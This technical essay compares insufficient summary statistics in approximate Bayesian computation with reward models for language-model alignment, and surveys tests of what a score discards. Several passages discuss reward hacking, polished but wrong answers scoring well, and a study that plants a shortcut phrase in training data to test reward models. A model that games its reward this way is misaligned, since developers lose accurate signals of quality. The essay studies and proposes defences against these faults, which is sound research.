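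A calibration test can also miss an insufficient statistic. At zero tolerance, ABC returns the exact posterior given the statistic, which is calibrated however little information the statistic contains. Prangle and colleagues warn that a statistic with no information about a parameter passes the test at every tolerance. Their version for model choice has the same limitation. It checks, for example, that models given a probability of about 70% are the true model about 70% of the time. ABC based on the sum of the counts would pass this test for the Poisson and geometric models, even though the full data could separate them far better.

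Prangle and colleagues suggest a variant that could detect the loss, though they leave open whether it is practical. The analyst selects test data sets that resemble the full observed data, but still runs ABC on the summary statistic. Suppose ten coin tosses gave seven heads, the prior is uniform, and the summary statistic is the first toss alone. The ordinary test finds no problem. But if the analyst tests on simulated data with seven heads in any order, the recorded shares average 0.58 instead of 0.5, and 200 data sets are enough to show the difference clearly. In larger problems, however, almost no simulation resembles the full data.

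### A calibrated reward can still be insufficient

The same loophole exists for reward models. A score is calibrated for honesty if, among answers that score 0.7, for example, 70% are honest. In the polish example, a reward of 2/3 for polished answers and 2/7 for plain ones is perfectly calibrated, as are two very different scores:

| Score | Calibration error | Mean squared error | Insufficiency error (nats) |
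|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.916 |
| 2/3 if polished, 2/7 if plain | 0 | 0.21 | 0.829 |
| 1 if honest, 0 if wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Calibration is still useful for choosing the acceptance rule. If designers want the base distribution reweighted by each response's probability of being good, as in the case Pandey and colleagues describe, the best rule accepts each response in proportion to its calibrated score. In the polish example, this rule gives the same accepted distribution as the best rule found earlier, and 52% of accepted answers are still wrong.

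*Beyond calibration* (2022) explains that a calibrated classifier's score only has to match the average true probability among cases with that score, though people often take it as the true probability for each case. The error due to variation around that average is the *grouping loss*. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies this to language models' confidence in their own answers. Overconfidence and underconfidence at the same stated level can cancel out, leaving a calibration error of zero.

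In the table, grouping loss accounts for the whole mean squared error of 0.21, because every answer is definitely honest or definitely wrong. But the same error could arise if honesty were partly random and no score could predict it better, so a developer who sees only the scores and the overall error can't tell how much a better score would help.

Preference training fixes only the differences between reward scores, so the scores are not probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes correcting this with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from scores to observed win rates. This can improve calibration, but it cannot separate responses that have the same score, and it gives different scores the same value wherever the step function is flat.

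Published results on calibration are fairly encouraging. *WildReward* uses half of a set of response pairs to convert score differences into confidence levels, and the other half to test those levels. On average, confidence differs from accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests reward models on choosing the best of four responses and finds that well-calibrated models tend to be accurate, though the correlation is imperfect. Neither result shows how much information the scores leave out.

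A calibration test detects some changes in what a score means. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that the relation between score and quality shifts as a model trains against the reward. If training reduced the share of polished answers that are honest from two thirds to one half, a score of 2/3 for those answers would become overconfident. A calibration test would show this on fresh responses but not on responses from before training.

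### Simulation-based calibration

*Simulation-based calibration checking* (SBC) is a more general relative of the coverage test. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, describe a version that can, in principle, detect any error in a posterior. The steps are:

1. Draw a true parameter value from the prior and simulate data from it.
2. Use the method under test to draw M values from its posterior for those data.
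3. Calculate a *test quantity*, a single number, for the true value and for each posterior draw.
4. Record the rank of the true value, meaning how many draws have a lower test quantity, with ties broken at random.
5. Repeat, and check that all ranks from 0 to M are equally common.

If the method is correct, the true value and the posterior draws all come from the same distribution given the data, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank among the draws. Analysts have usually used the parameter itself as the test quantity. With that choice, a method that ignores the data and returns the prior passes SBC, just as it passes the coverage test, and many researchers believed that SBC could never detect this failure.

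Modrák and colleagues show that a calibration test can detect a method that ignores the data if the test quantity depends on the data as well as the parameter. Suppose a method should infer θ, a coin's probability of heads, from a single toss, but ignores the toss and draws θ from its uniform prior. The true θ tends to rank high among the draws after heads and low after tails, and these errors cancel out, so a test that ranks θ alone misses the problem. If the test quantity is instead θ after heads and 1 − θ after tails, the true value tends to rank high in both cases. On average, two thirds of the draws fall below it, compared with half for a correct method.

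They prove that a method that uses only part of the data, but uses that part correctly, passes the calibration test for every quantity that depends on the data only through that part. ABC at zero tolerance therefore passes for any quantity calculated from θ and the summary statistic, however insufficient the statistic is. The test can detect the lost information only if the test quantity involves something the statistic left out.

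The ratio of the correct posterior density to the density that the method actually uses detects every error, apart from differences that have probability zero. But calculating this ratio requires the correct posterior, so Modrák and colleagues recommend the likelihood as a practical default. In tests with three observations from a two-dimensional normal distribution, the likelihood detected a method that returned the prior within a handful of simulations, and one that ignored a single observation within about 20. With 20 observations, ignoring one changed the posterior so little that the likelihood of the full data showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the ignored observation alone still revealed the problem relatively quickly.

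ABC users usually can't calculate the likelihood, but they can still combine the parameter with a feature of the data that the statistic omits. They have to guess which feature matters, and testing many features produces more false alarms.

Like the coverage test, SBC cannot show whether the assumed model fits the real data. Standard SBC also averages over the whole prior, so a method may pass even if it works badly for the observed data. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second problem by checking the method conditional on the observed data.

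### What the test quantity would have to be for responses

Developers can apply the rank procedure to reward models if they have some responses known to follow the target distribution. For each target response, they would draw M base responses with the same score, calculate a test quantity for all M + 1 responses, and record the target response's rank. If the score is sufficient, target and base responses with the same score follow the same distribution, so every rank should be equally common.

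The reward itself can't be the test quantity, because all the responses being compared have the same reward and every rank would be a random tie-break. The same is true of anything that the reward determines. By analogy with Modrák and colleagues' result, the quantity that detects every insufficiency is

π*(y | r) / π0(y | r)

This ratio measures how many times as often a response occurs in the target as among base responses with the same score. In the polish example, it is 1.5 for honest, polished answers, 3.5 for honest, plain ones and 0 for wrong answers. An intended answer would outrank an average of 76% of the base answers with the same score, counting ties as half. A figure of 50% would indicate that the score is sufficient.

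Anyone who could calculate this ratio would hardly need the test, because they could include it in the acceptance rule and reach the target directly. A practical test can use any quantity that varies among responses with equal scores and is higher or lower, on average, for the intended ones. For polished answers, a fact-check result would qualify. Length would not qualify if honest and wrong answers were equally long, and a test based on it would pass even though a third of the polished answers were wrong.

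Developers also have no equivalent of SBC's simulator, which supplies the true parameter every time. They have to get intended responses from people or from some other independent check. If those people are as easily impressed by polish as the raters who trained the reward model, the sample will include wrong answers too, and the test may pass for that reason alone.

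## Which checks reveal information that the reward model discards?

A calibrated score can still omit most of what matters, so calibration tests can't show what a reward model discards. Developers need evidence other than the score, either independent judgements of quality or examples of the responses they want.

### The condition to test

Let Q be an independent judgement of whether a response is good, made for instance by an expert who checks every fact. If the score keeps everything relevant to Q, then among responses with the same score, no other feature of the response helps to predict Q:

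P(Q | y) = P(Q | r(y))

If designers want to reweight the base distribution by each response's probability of passing this judgement, the condition is equivalent to the reachability condition. Testing it requires judgements of the model's own responses but no samples from the target.

*Mutual information*, I(Q; y), is the average reduction in uncertainty about Q from seeing the response. Barnes, Filippi and colleagues (2018), in *Considerate Approaches to Achieving Sufficiency for ABC model selection*, prove that a statistic is sufficient exactly when the full data provide no further information once the statistic is known. For a reward model, the information lost is the *conditional mutual information*

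I(Q; y | r) = I(Q; y) − I(Q; r)

In the polish example, 40% of base answers are honest, so the uncertainty about honesty is 0.673 nats. Reading the full response removes all of this uncertainty, but knowing only whether the answer is polished leaves 0.610 nats on average. The score therefore removes 0.063 of the 0.673 nats, or about 9%.

The 0.610 nats lost is a weighted average of two insufficiency errors, 0.829 nats for a target of honest answers (weight 0.4) and 0.464 nats for a target of wrong answers (weight 0.6). *Unifying Summary Statistic Selection for Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Hoffmann and Onnela, 2026) derives the corresponding identity for ABC, where the information a statistic loses equals the average KL divergence from the full posterior to the posterior given the statistic. The paper adds that analysts with finite computing resources generally can't verify that a statistic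 has lost nothing.

The same is true of reward models, because nobody can test every feature of a text. But any single feature f gives a lower bound on the information lost. Developers can fit one model that predicts Q from the score and another that predicts Q from both the score and f, then compare their average log losses on new responses. The difference estimates I(Q; f | r), which can't exceed the total information lost. In the polish example, a fact-checker that is right 90% of the time would reveal 0.315 of the 0.610 nats. Word count would reveal nothing if it were unrelated to honesty.

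The judgement Q can be wrong too. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) analyses comparisons between two versions of a system. If the judge is equally accurate on both, its errors only shrink the measured difference, by 15% in the paper's example. If its accuracy differs between them, the errors can reverse the result. Suppose a judge approves every honest answer, half of the wrong answers that are polished, and none of the wrong answers that are plain. A model that gives only polished answers, 67% of them honest, would have an approval rate of 83% and beat a model that gives only plain answers, 75% of them honest.

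### Whether it matters which model wrote the response

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use a quick measurement, such as blood pressure, in place of a slow outcome, such as stroke. The *Prentice criterion* requires that a treatment have no further effect on the outcome once the quick measurement is known. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) applies it to experiments that use a language model's responses in place of people's. For a reward model, the "treatment" is which model writes the responses.

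In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose a practical test of a weaker version of this condition. They collect expensive quality labels for a small sample of one model's responses and fit a non-decreasing function that predicts quality from a cheap score. For each other model, they label a small sample of its responses and check whether the function's average prediction error is zero.

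One test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Predictions fitted to the base model's responses also worked for a near-copy, a stronger model and a model with a different prompt. They failed for a deliberately unhelpful model, whose responses were 0.31 worse on average than predicted. 95% confidence intervals calculated from raw, uncalibrated scores did not contain the true average in any of 50 runs.

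Passing this test doesn't make a score sufficient. In the polish example, any model produced by selecting on polish would pass, because two thirds of its polished answers and two sevenths of its plain ones would still be honest. A model that gave only honest answers, half of them polished, would fail because its honesty rate would be 52 percentage points higher than predicted. The test shows whether developers can use a score to estimate a particular model's average quality. Landesberg and Narayan also got the expensive labels from GPT-5, so their test can't detect faults that GPT-5 misses.

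### Adding a statistic

In ABC, the classic test for lost information comes from Joyce and Marjoram (2008), in *Approximately Sufficient Statistics and Bayesian Computation*. An analyst starts with a few statistics and a list of candidates, then:

1. Runs ABC with the current statistics.
2. Runs it again with one candidate added.
3. Divides the second posterior by the first at each value of the parameter.
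4. Keeps the candidate if this ratio differs from one by more than a chosen threshold at any value.
5. Repeats until no remaining candidate qualifies.

*Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) explains that adding a statistic to a sufficient set leaves the posterior unchanged. Comparing the posteriors with and without the added statistic is an exact check for insufficiency only if both are known perfectly, and ABC only estimates them.

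Hoffmann and Onnela criticise the use of the largest ratio. If two normal posteriors have the same mean but slightly different variances, the logarithm of their ratio grows without limit far from the mean, where neither has much probability. Averaging the log ratio over the posterior avoids this and gives the KL divergence. Blum, Nunes and colleagues (2012) also object, in *A Comparative Review of Dimension Reduction Methods in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, that a change in the posterior is not always an improvement. Adding an uninformative statistic can move the posterior away from the truth if the model is unlikely to produce the statistic's observed value.

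Barnes and colleagues tried a version of the test on a problem with a known answer. They generated 100 data sets, each with 15 observations from a normal distribution with an unknown mean. The candidate statistics were the sample mean, the sum of squared deviations, the range, the maximum and a random number. For estimating the mean, the method selected the sample mean every time, but it also added the unnecessary maximum in 14 cases. It then searched for further statistics to distinguish this model from one with a larger variance. It added the sum of squared deviations, which completes a sufficient set, in 84 cases and the random number in one.

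The test needs a change before it can work for reward models, because developers have no observed value of a new feature to match. If they accepted only responses with an even number of words, the accepted distribution would change without moving closer to the target. Independent judgements can determine how to use the feature instead:

1. Collect judgements of a random sample of base responses.
2. Estimate the probability that a response is good from the score alone, and again from the score and the new feature.
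3. Accept responses in proportion to each estimate.
4. Compare the two accepted distributions.

If the feature adds no information, the two estimates differ only by sampling error, and so do the accepted distributions. In the polish example, adding the fact-checker that is right 90% of the time would raise the share of honest answers from 48% to 79%. The new feature could also be a second reward model's score, but two reward models trained on the same comparisons may discard the same information.

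Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, ran a similar check with raters' choices instead of independent judgements. They used a public collection of about 169,000 pairs of responses, in which raters had chosen the more helpful or less harmful one. They added up to four features to reward models that otherwise saw only the text. The table shows how often their best model agreed with the raters on test pairs.

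| Feature added | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Whether the response is a refusal | 74% |
| Length | 75% |
| Similarity between prompt and response | 77% |
| Toxicity | 78% |
| All four | 83% |

With about 8,500 test pairs, sampling error is only around half a percentage point, so the text-only model clearly missed information that predicts raters' choices. All ten of the tested models improved. But the improved model still gives each response a single score, and its added features are computed from the text or the prompt, so the fault was in the original model's training, not in the use of a single number. The result doesn't show whether the improved model is better at recognising quality, because raters may have chosen responses for bad reasons.

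### Comparing responses with equal scores

If developers have examples of the responses they want, they can test whether π*(y | r) = π0(y | r) directly:

1. Collect reference responses that follow the target distribution, and score them.
2. For each one, find a base response to the same prompt with nearly the same score.
3. Train a classifier on half of these pairs to tell reference responses from base responses.
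4. Measure its accuracy on the other half.

If the score is sufficient, the classifier will be correct about half the time. This test makes the same comparison as the rank procedure based on simulation-based calibration, but developers don't have to guess in advance which feature matters, because the classifier can search for one.

In the polish example, the best classifier would label honest answers as reference responses and wrong ones as base responses, and it would be right 76% of the time. A test on about 26 responses would have an 80% chance of detecting that this accuracy is better than chance, at the 5% significance level. If the discarded information allowed an accuracy of only 52%, the test would need about 4,900 responses. The classifier's estimated log odds can also measure how much information is lost. If they are accurate, their average over the reference responses is the insufficiency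 error, which is 0.829 nats here.

ABC users can't run quite the same test, because they have no sample from the exact posterior. Barnes and colleagues instead use the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the parameter values accepted with and without an extra statistic.

The main danger for developers is that reference responses may differ from base responses in style. If experts write the references and a language model writes the rest, the classifier can succeed by recognising the author. An existing benchmark shows how easily this could happen. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for superficial features that predict which responses the benchmark labels as good. Markdown headers predicted the label on factual questions, and a teacherly opening predicted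 it on mathematics problems. On safety prompts, the odds of being the good response were 161 times higher for apologetic refusals. The search didn't involve a reward model, so it doesn't show which of these features a particular model's score already captures.

Matching style reduces this problem and can expose a reward model that relies on style. *SteerRM* (2026) cites earlier results from the RM-Bench benchmark, where many reward models had near-random accuracy on hard items that controlled for style.

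Another solution is to have experts pick the reference responses from the base model's own output. Any remaining difference in style is then associated with quality as the experts judge it. This takes many judgements if good responses are rare (an average of 100 per reference if 1% of responses are good). It also can't supply good responses that the base model never gives.

Testing high scores takes many samples, because the base model rarely produces responses with matching scores. Developers could pool responses across a range of high scores, but the classifier might then detect differences in score rather than information the reward model discards.

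### Checking features outside the score

ABC analysts can also use a *posterior predictive check*. They simulate new data with the accepted parameter values, then compare it with the observed data on a feature that the summary statistic omits.

For example, suppose an analyst runs ABC on the sum of the counts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 from the earlier comparison of Poisson and geometric models, then checks the largest count. With the same priors as before, about 4% of new data sets from the Poisson model contain a count of 5 or more, compared with about 22% from the geometric model. The check therefore reveals a weakness of the Poisson model that can't be seen from the sum.

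*On predictive inference for intractable models via approximate Bayesian computation* explains that ABC's predictions agree with the exact ones at zero tolerance if the statistic is sufficient. However, agreement does not imply that the statistic is sufficient. If the model is correct, the observed data will usually look typical of ABC's predictions even when the statistic is insufficient, because losing information mostly makes the predictions less precise. Predictive checks in ABC are therefore better at detecting a wrong model than at detecting an insufficient statistic.

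Checks that compare accepted responses with what developers intended are more informative for alignment. Before selecting or training, developers can list the features that selecting by score should leave unchanged, along with any that it should change in a particular way, then measure them before and after. In the polish example, keeping only polished answers raises the share of honest answers from 40% to 67%, which looks like an improvement. Checking presentation as well would reveal that the plain answers have disappeared.

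A mismatch can also come from the acceptance rule. To find out whether the score is the cause, developers should compare accepted and reference responses with the same score.

Length is a common feature to check. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of different sizes by training a language model against each. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, scores tended to rise because responses became longer. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, length was much more stable, and the trained model was about 3% more accurate on the AIME25 mathematics test. Longer responses are not always worse, so a change in length is worth investigating but doesn't prove that the reward has omitted something. Google's comparison of a model's written reasoning with its solutions was a check of this kind.

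### Trials with a known answer

With simulated data, ABC users can measure how much accuracy they lose by relying on a statistic. They run ABC on a simulated data set as if it were the real one, as in a coverage test, but measure how far the estimates are from the true parameter value. This check detects a method that just returns the prior, which a coverage test can miss.

An estimate can have a large error even when the statistic is sufficient, because the full data may contain little information about the parameter. Analysts therefore compare several sets of statistics on the same problems. Blum and colleagues did this for three applications, using a million simulations for each and treating 100 of them as observed data. They measured how much each method reduced error relative to plain ABC with every available statistic. All the methods in the table also use regression adjustment.

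| Parameter | Every statistic | Joyce and Marjoram's test | Entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics: mutation rate | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| Genetics: recombination rate | 4% | 0% | 12% |
| Steel: first parameter | 49% | 19% | 52% |
| Steel: second parameter | 45% | 15% | 50% |
| Steel: third parameter | 27% | 13% | 32% |

The entropy method searches for statistics that give a concentrated posterior, then tests them on simulated data sets similar to the observed one. A statistic can fail Joyce and Marjoram's test and still be useful. In the steel application, analysts who relied on that test would have done much worse than if they had kept every statistic.

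For reward models, the equivalent of a known parameter is a "gold" reward that stands in for true quality, as in the experiments on over-optimisation. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use a toxicity classifier as the gold reward. They train a language model to produce text that the classifier rates as less toxic, then try to infer the reward from pairs of responses written by the trained and original models. Because they know the true reward, they can train another model on the inferred one and compare the results. They report similar reductions in toxicity. They also add irrelevant keywords to prompts, which should make a sound reward model less certain but may make one that has learned a shortcut overconfident.

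Researchers can also test a reward model without a gold reward by planting a shortcut in training data that is unrelated to quality, so that any reliance on it is a fault. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) fine-tuned an initial model on data in which the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" preceded assistant messages with probability 0.8. A standard reward model's accuracy then fell by 11.4 on test data similar to its training data and by 5.8 on less similar data, compared with a version trained on unaltered data. A reward model that ignores a fixed phrase may still overrate confident writing.

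A gold reward is useful only if it measures something the tested reward model misses. If both measure polish but not honesty, selecting responses with one will appear to work perfectly when the results are scored with the other. In terms of mutual information, the test would give I(Q; y | r) = 0 because the gold reward Q also omits honesty. This overlap is most likely when the two models learned from similar data or from the same raters. A toxicity classifier is a clearer standard, but recovering toxicity information is weak evidence of success on harder qualities such as truthfulness.

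### Do reward benchmarks predict later performance?

Reward benchmarks let developers test a reward model without collecting their own judgements. Each item contains responses that the benchmark's creators have already labelled as good or bad, and the model succeeds if it gives the good one the highest score. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on most of RewardBench 2. The best model in Malik and colleagues' results averaged 84.1% across six subjects, but scored only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

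One part of the benchmark tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good responses. Its questions have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. If it scored "red" much higher than "green", developers who selected responses by score would get less variety. A standard comparison of one good and one bad answer would not reveal this difference.

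Evidence is mixed on whether reward model benchmarks predict later performance. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with the quality of best-of-N selection. The scores were less reliable for predicting performance after reinforcement learning, which could drop significantly if the reward model and the trained model came from different model families.

*R-Align* (2026) reports weaker correlations for reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Their accuracy on three benchmarks had correlations of only 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 with the performance of models trained with them. A stricter measure that also considers whether their reasons are sound had a correlation of 0.95 on the first benchmark, HelpSteer3. This suggests that a bare verdict leaves out useful information, because a reward model can pick the right response for a bad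 reason. Accuracy may have correlated weakly on HelpSteer3 partly because the reward models all scored between about 73% and 76%.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks that test whether reward models can recognise individual users' preferences. One benchmark's ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N selection and 0.37 with their ranking in reinforcement learning. The correlations for the other two benchmarks were at most 0.14. These results provide little evidence that one benchmark is better than another, because only six models were ranked and even a correlation of 0.8 could arise by chance with so few.

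Benchmarks also use responses from a fixed set of models. RewardBench 2 draws on 20 models and some human writers, and a reward model may detect their mistakes but miss those of the model that developers want to improve. Strict selection makes this problem worse because it favours unusual responses, which a benchmark is unlikely to include. Developers therefore need independent judgements of their own model's responses, especially the high-scoring ones, to find out what the score omits.

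## Can more statistics or statistical corrections repair the selection?

Designers who find that a reward model discards something important can add scores, correct the score they have, or change the responses they select from. ABC analysts have tried similar repairs, but adding statistics to keep more information also makes close matches rarer.

### More statistics, fewer matches

Sisson and colleagues give a small example in which the choice of statistic affects only the cost. Two experiments of five trials each have the same unknown probability of success, with a uniform prior. The first produces one success and the second produces two. An analyst who insists on an exact match could compare any of three statistics:

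| Statistic | Observed value | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both counts, in order | 1, then 2 | 0.038 |
| Both counts, sorted | 1 and 2 | 0.076 |
| Total | 3 | 0.091 |

All three are sufficient, so matching more detail than the total only wastes simulations, as in the earlier coin example, and the waste grows with the number of experiments.

When the tolerance is above zero, an extra statistic can also make the estimate worse. Suppose two independent statistics estimate a parameter θ, with variances 1 and 4. Their best weighted average has variance 0.8. But if the analyst uses Euclidean distance, with a tolerance that is small but well above the statistics' random error, ABC gives them equal weight. The estimate then has variance 1.25, which is higher than that of the first statistic alone.

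Li and Fearnhead (2015), in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Approximate Bayesian Computation Estimators*, prove that this loss disappears if the kernel's covariance is proportional to that of the statistics. It also disappears if there are only as many statistics as parameters, and they show how to shorten any longer summary to that length. Let B be the matrix of derivatives of the statistics' limits with respect to the parameters, and let A be the statistics' covariance matrix, both at the true parameter value. The short summary is

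BᵀA⁻¹S

The original summary S contains information BᵀA⁻¹B about the parameters. For the short summary, this same matrix is both the derivative and the covariance, so its information is

(BᵀA⁻¹B)(BᵀA⁻¹B)⁻¹(BᵀA⁻¹B) = BᵀA⁻¹B

To first order, nothing is lost. In the example, the formula gives S₁ + S₂/4, which is proportional to the best weighted average.

The result applies to large data sets with approximately normal statistics. It concerns the accuracy of the posterior mean, not the posterior's full shape. The analyst also has to estimate A and B, because the true parameter value is unknown. The short summary preserves only the information in the long one, so anything the long one omits is still missing.

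### Learned statistics and whole data sets

Analysts can also train a neural network to predict the parameters from raw simulated data and use its predictions as the summary statistics, as in *Learning Summary Statistic for Approximate Bayesian Computation via Deep Neural Network* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2015). This method is semi-automatic ABC with a more flexible regression, so the predictions approximate the posterior mean.

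One test used a series of 100 values from a moving-average model with two unknown parameters, for which the exact posterior is known. The table compares three choices of statistic.

| Statistics | Standard deviation of θ₁ | Standard deviation of θ₂ | Correlation of θ₁ and θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Neural network | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Covariances at lags 1 and 2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
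| Linear regression | 0.52 | 0.46 | −0.06 |

The linear regression performed poorly because it used only powers of individual values, which can't express the products of neighbouring values that matter here. The network performed better, but training it took a million simulated series and about 23 minutes, compared with 46 seconds for the regression. Its posterior also understated the correlation. The tolerance may explain some of this error, but a statistic that preserves the posterior mean doesn't necessarily preserve the posterior's shape.

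Jiang and colleagues show that predicting more functions of the parameters, such as squares and products, can recover the whole posterior in the limit. But each function adds another number to match, which brings back the original trade-off. Similarly, developers could train a reward model to predict both the average and the spread of raters' scores, but they would then have to decide how to select on two numbers.

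Comparing whole data sets avoids having to choose statistics. If the observations are independent, the analyst can sort both data sets first, which doubled the acceptance rate in the example with two experiments. For single numbers, the average gap between sorted values is a form of Wasserstein distance. Sorting independent observations loses no information, but Sisson and colleagues warn that a close match is still extremely unlikely with 1,000 continuous observations. The analyst therefore replaces the insufficiency error with a large tolerance error. Comparing a response with a reference answer word by word would have the same problem, since two good answers can share very little wording.

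### Several criteria

Designers can score responses on several criteria instead of one. Suppose they add a perfect honesty score to the polish score in the four-answer example. Honesty alone would be enough to reach the target, but if they first add the criteria together, the result depends on the weights:

| Kind of answer | Base distribution | Honesty + polish | 2 × honesty + polish |
|---|---|---|---|
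| Honest, polished | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Honest, plain | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, polished | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When honesty and polish have equal weight, honest but plain answers get the same score as wrong but polished ones. The insufficiency error is 0.203 nats, down from 0.829 with polish alone, and the best acceptance rule gives 83% honest answers. Doubling the weight on honesty gives each kind of answer its own score, so accepting every answer that scores at least 2 reaches the target.

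A sum can therefore be as good as the separate criteria, just as Li and Fearnhead's short summary can be as good as the long one. But designers have to know the right weights. If they keep the separate scores, they can correct badly chosen weights later, whereas the equal-weight sum alone doesn't show which answers scoring 1 are honest.

Setting a separate threshold for each criterion avoids choosing weights but makes acceptance rarer. If half of the responses pass each of ten independent criteria, only about one in 1,000 passes all ten. A new criterion also helps only if it adds new information about quality. A second polish score would make selection take more computation without reducing the insufficiency error.

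*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward model that represents each response with many internal, non-negative factors. The reward is a weighted sum of these factors, using the same non-negative weights for every response. Training pushes most factors and weights towards zero to reduce the influence of superficial features.

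A two-billion-parameter version trained on 40,000 comparisons agreed with 74.2% of held-out preferences, compared with 68.8% for a standard reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble of standard models. On a test set in which the worse responses are deliberately longer, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123. This suggests that the new score mixes fewer long, bad responses with short, good ones, which would reduce the insufficiency error. But the factors come from the same kind of comparisons as an ordinary reward, so they can't reveal a fault that raters never noticed. The model also adds the factors into one score before selection, using weights learned from those comparisons.

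### Rewards with uncertainty

A reward model can also estimate how uncertain each score is. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, treat some of the reward model's weights as uncertain and approximate their posterior with a normal distribution. Each response then has a mean reward r and a variance Λ, which is usually larger for responses unlike the training data. They select on

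r − k√Λ or r − kΛ

where a larger k penalises uncertainty more.

They tested this with a 70-million-parameter reward model and a larger one as the gold judge, using 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the gold reward eventually fell as N increased in best-of-N selection. Both penalties gave considerably better results, as did averaging the scores of several separately trained reward models.

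Averaging removes only the errors that the models don't share. If each model's error has variance 1 and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the average of m models has error variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6, and adding more can't reduce it below 0.5. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which every member of an ensemble overrated the same responses. Their formula for an ensemble's uncertainty assumes independent errors, so the estimated variance shrinks towards zero as the ensemble grows, even if a large shared error remains.

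These methods mainly limit over-selection, which is a form of acceptance error. Uncertainty is also a second statistic, so it can reduce the insufficiency error if reward estimates are more uncertain for bad responses than for good ones with the same reward. It would not help in the polish example if raters consistently liked polished answers. Every reward model in an ensemble would then give wrong polished answers high rewards with little uncertainty, and a larger uncertainty penalty would not make the accepted polished answers more honest.

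### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity more directly. They train a small network on ordinary responses from the base model to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. Its predictions tend to be worse for unusual responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the network's squared error from the reward. Calculating this penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the response.

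They trained the network only on GSM8K mathematics problems and tested it on three benchmarks. The table shows accuracy when selecting from 512 responses.

| Benchmark | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty helped on every benchmark, but on the two harder ones it worked better without the reward. Even on GSM8K, selecting the most familiar response without using the reward gave most of the improvement. At this level of strictness, the reward therefore added little or made results worse.

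Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one of their examples, the reward ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. Only the correct answer followed the requested format.

Like an uncertainty estimate, the penalty mainly reduces over-selection. It can separate equally scored responses if the bad ones are unusual, but the wrong, polished answers in the earlier example make up a tenth of the base distribution and would probably not count as unusual. It also penalizes good responses that are unusual. If the target includes many of these, a strong penalty moves the output away from the target.

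In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) retrain the reward model to lower suspicious scores. They repeatedly select the best of several responses under the current reward, then adjust the reward model to score these winners lower relative to reference responses. A second term in the training objective keeps the reward consistent with recorded human comparisons. On a summarisation task, the share of selected summaries that beat human-written ones rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. They could also train a language model against the new reward without a KL penalty.

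This method can correct high scores that the comparisons don't support, which may reduce both errors. But if raters consistently preferred polished answers, lowering those answers' scores would make the reward fit the comparisons worse, so training would tend to preserve the preference for polish.

### Written feedback

An expert's written feedback can explain why a response is bad, which a score alone can't do. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests whether such feedback makes a reward model more reliable. In the main experiment, the language model Qwen3-8B writes short stories, and a copy of it acts as the reward model. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, acts as the expert and gives each story a written critique and a score.

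Training Qwen directly on the expert's scores raised its stories' average by 39 points out of 100. They use this gain as the maximum and measure how much of it cheaper methods recover:

| How the reward model learns from the expert | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% |
| A written rubric in its prompt | up to 35% |
| Fine-tuning on full critiques, smaller data sets | about 80% |
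| Fine-tuning on full critiques, largest data set | 100% |

The rubric method used about 50 times fewer expert judgements than direct training. Fine-tuning on critiques recovered 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer judgements, and all of it with three times fewer. A reward model trained only on the scores, with as much data as the largest set of critiques, was much less robust. After every update, the expert's scores of new stories began to fall within 200 training steps.

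Written feedback can reduce the insufficiency error by training the reward model to recognise qualities it would otherwise miss. The reward model still gives each story a single score, so the improvement comes from a better scalar. Ye and Benton also found that, with the same amount of data, critiques without the expert's scores worked as well as critiques with them.

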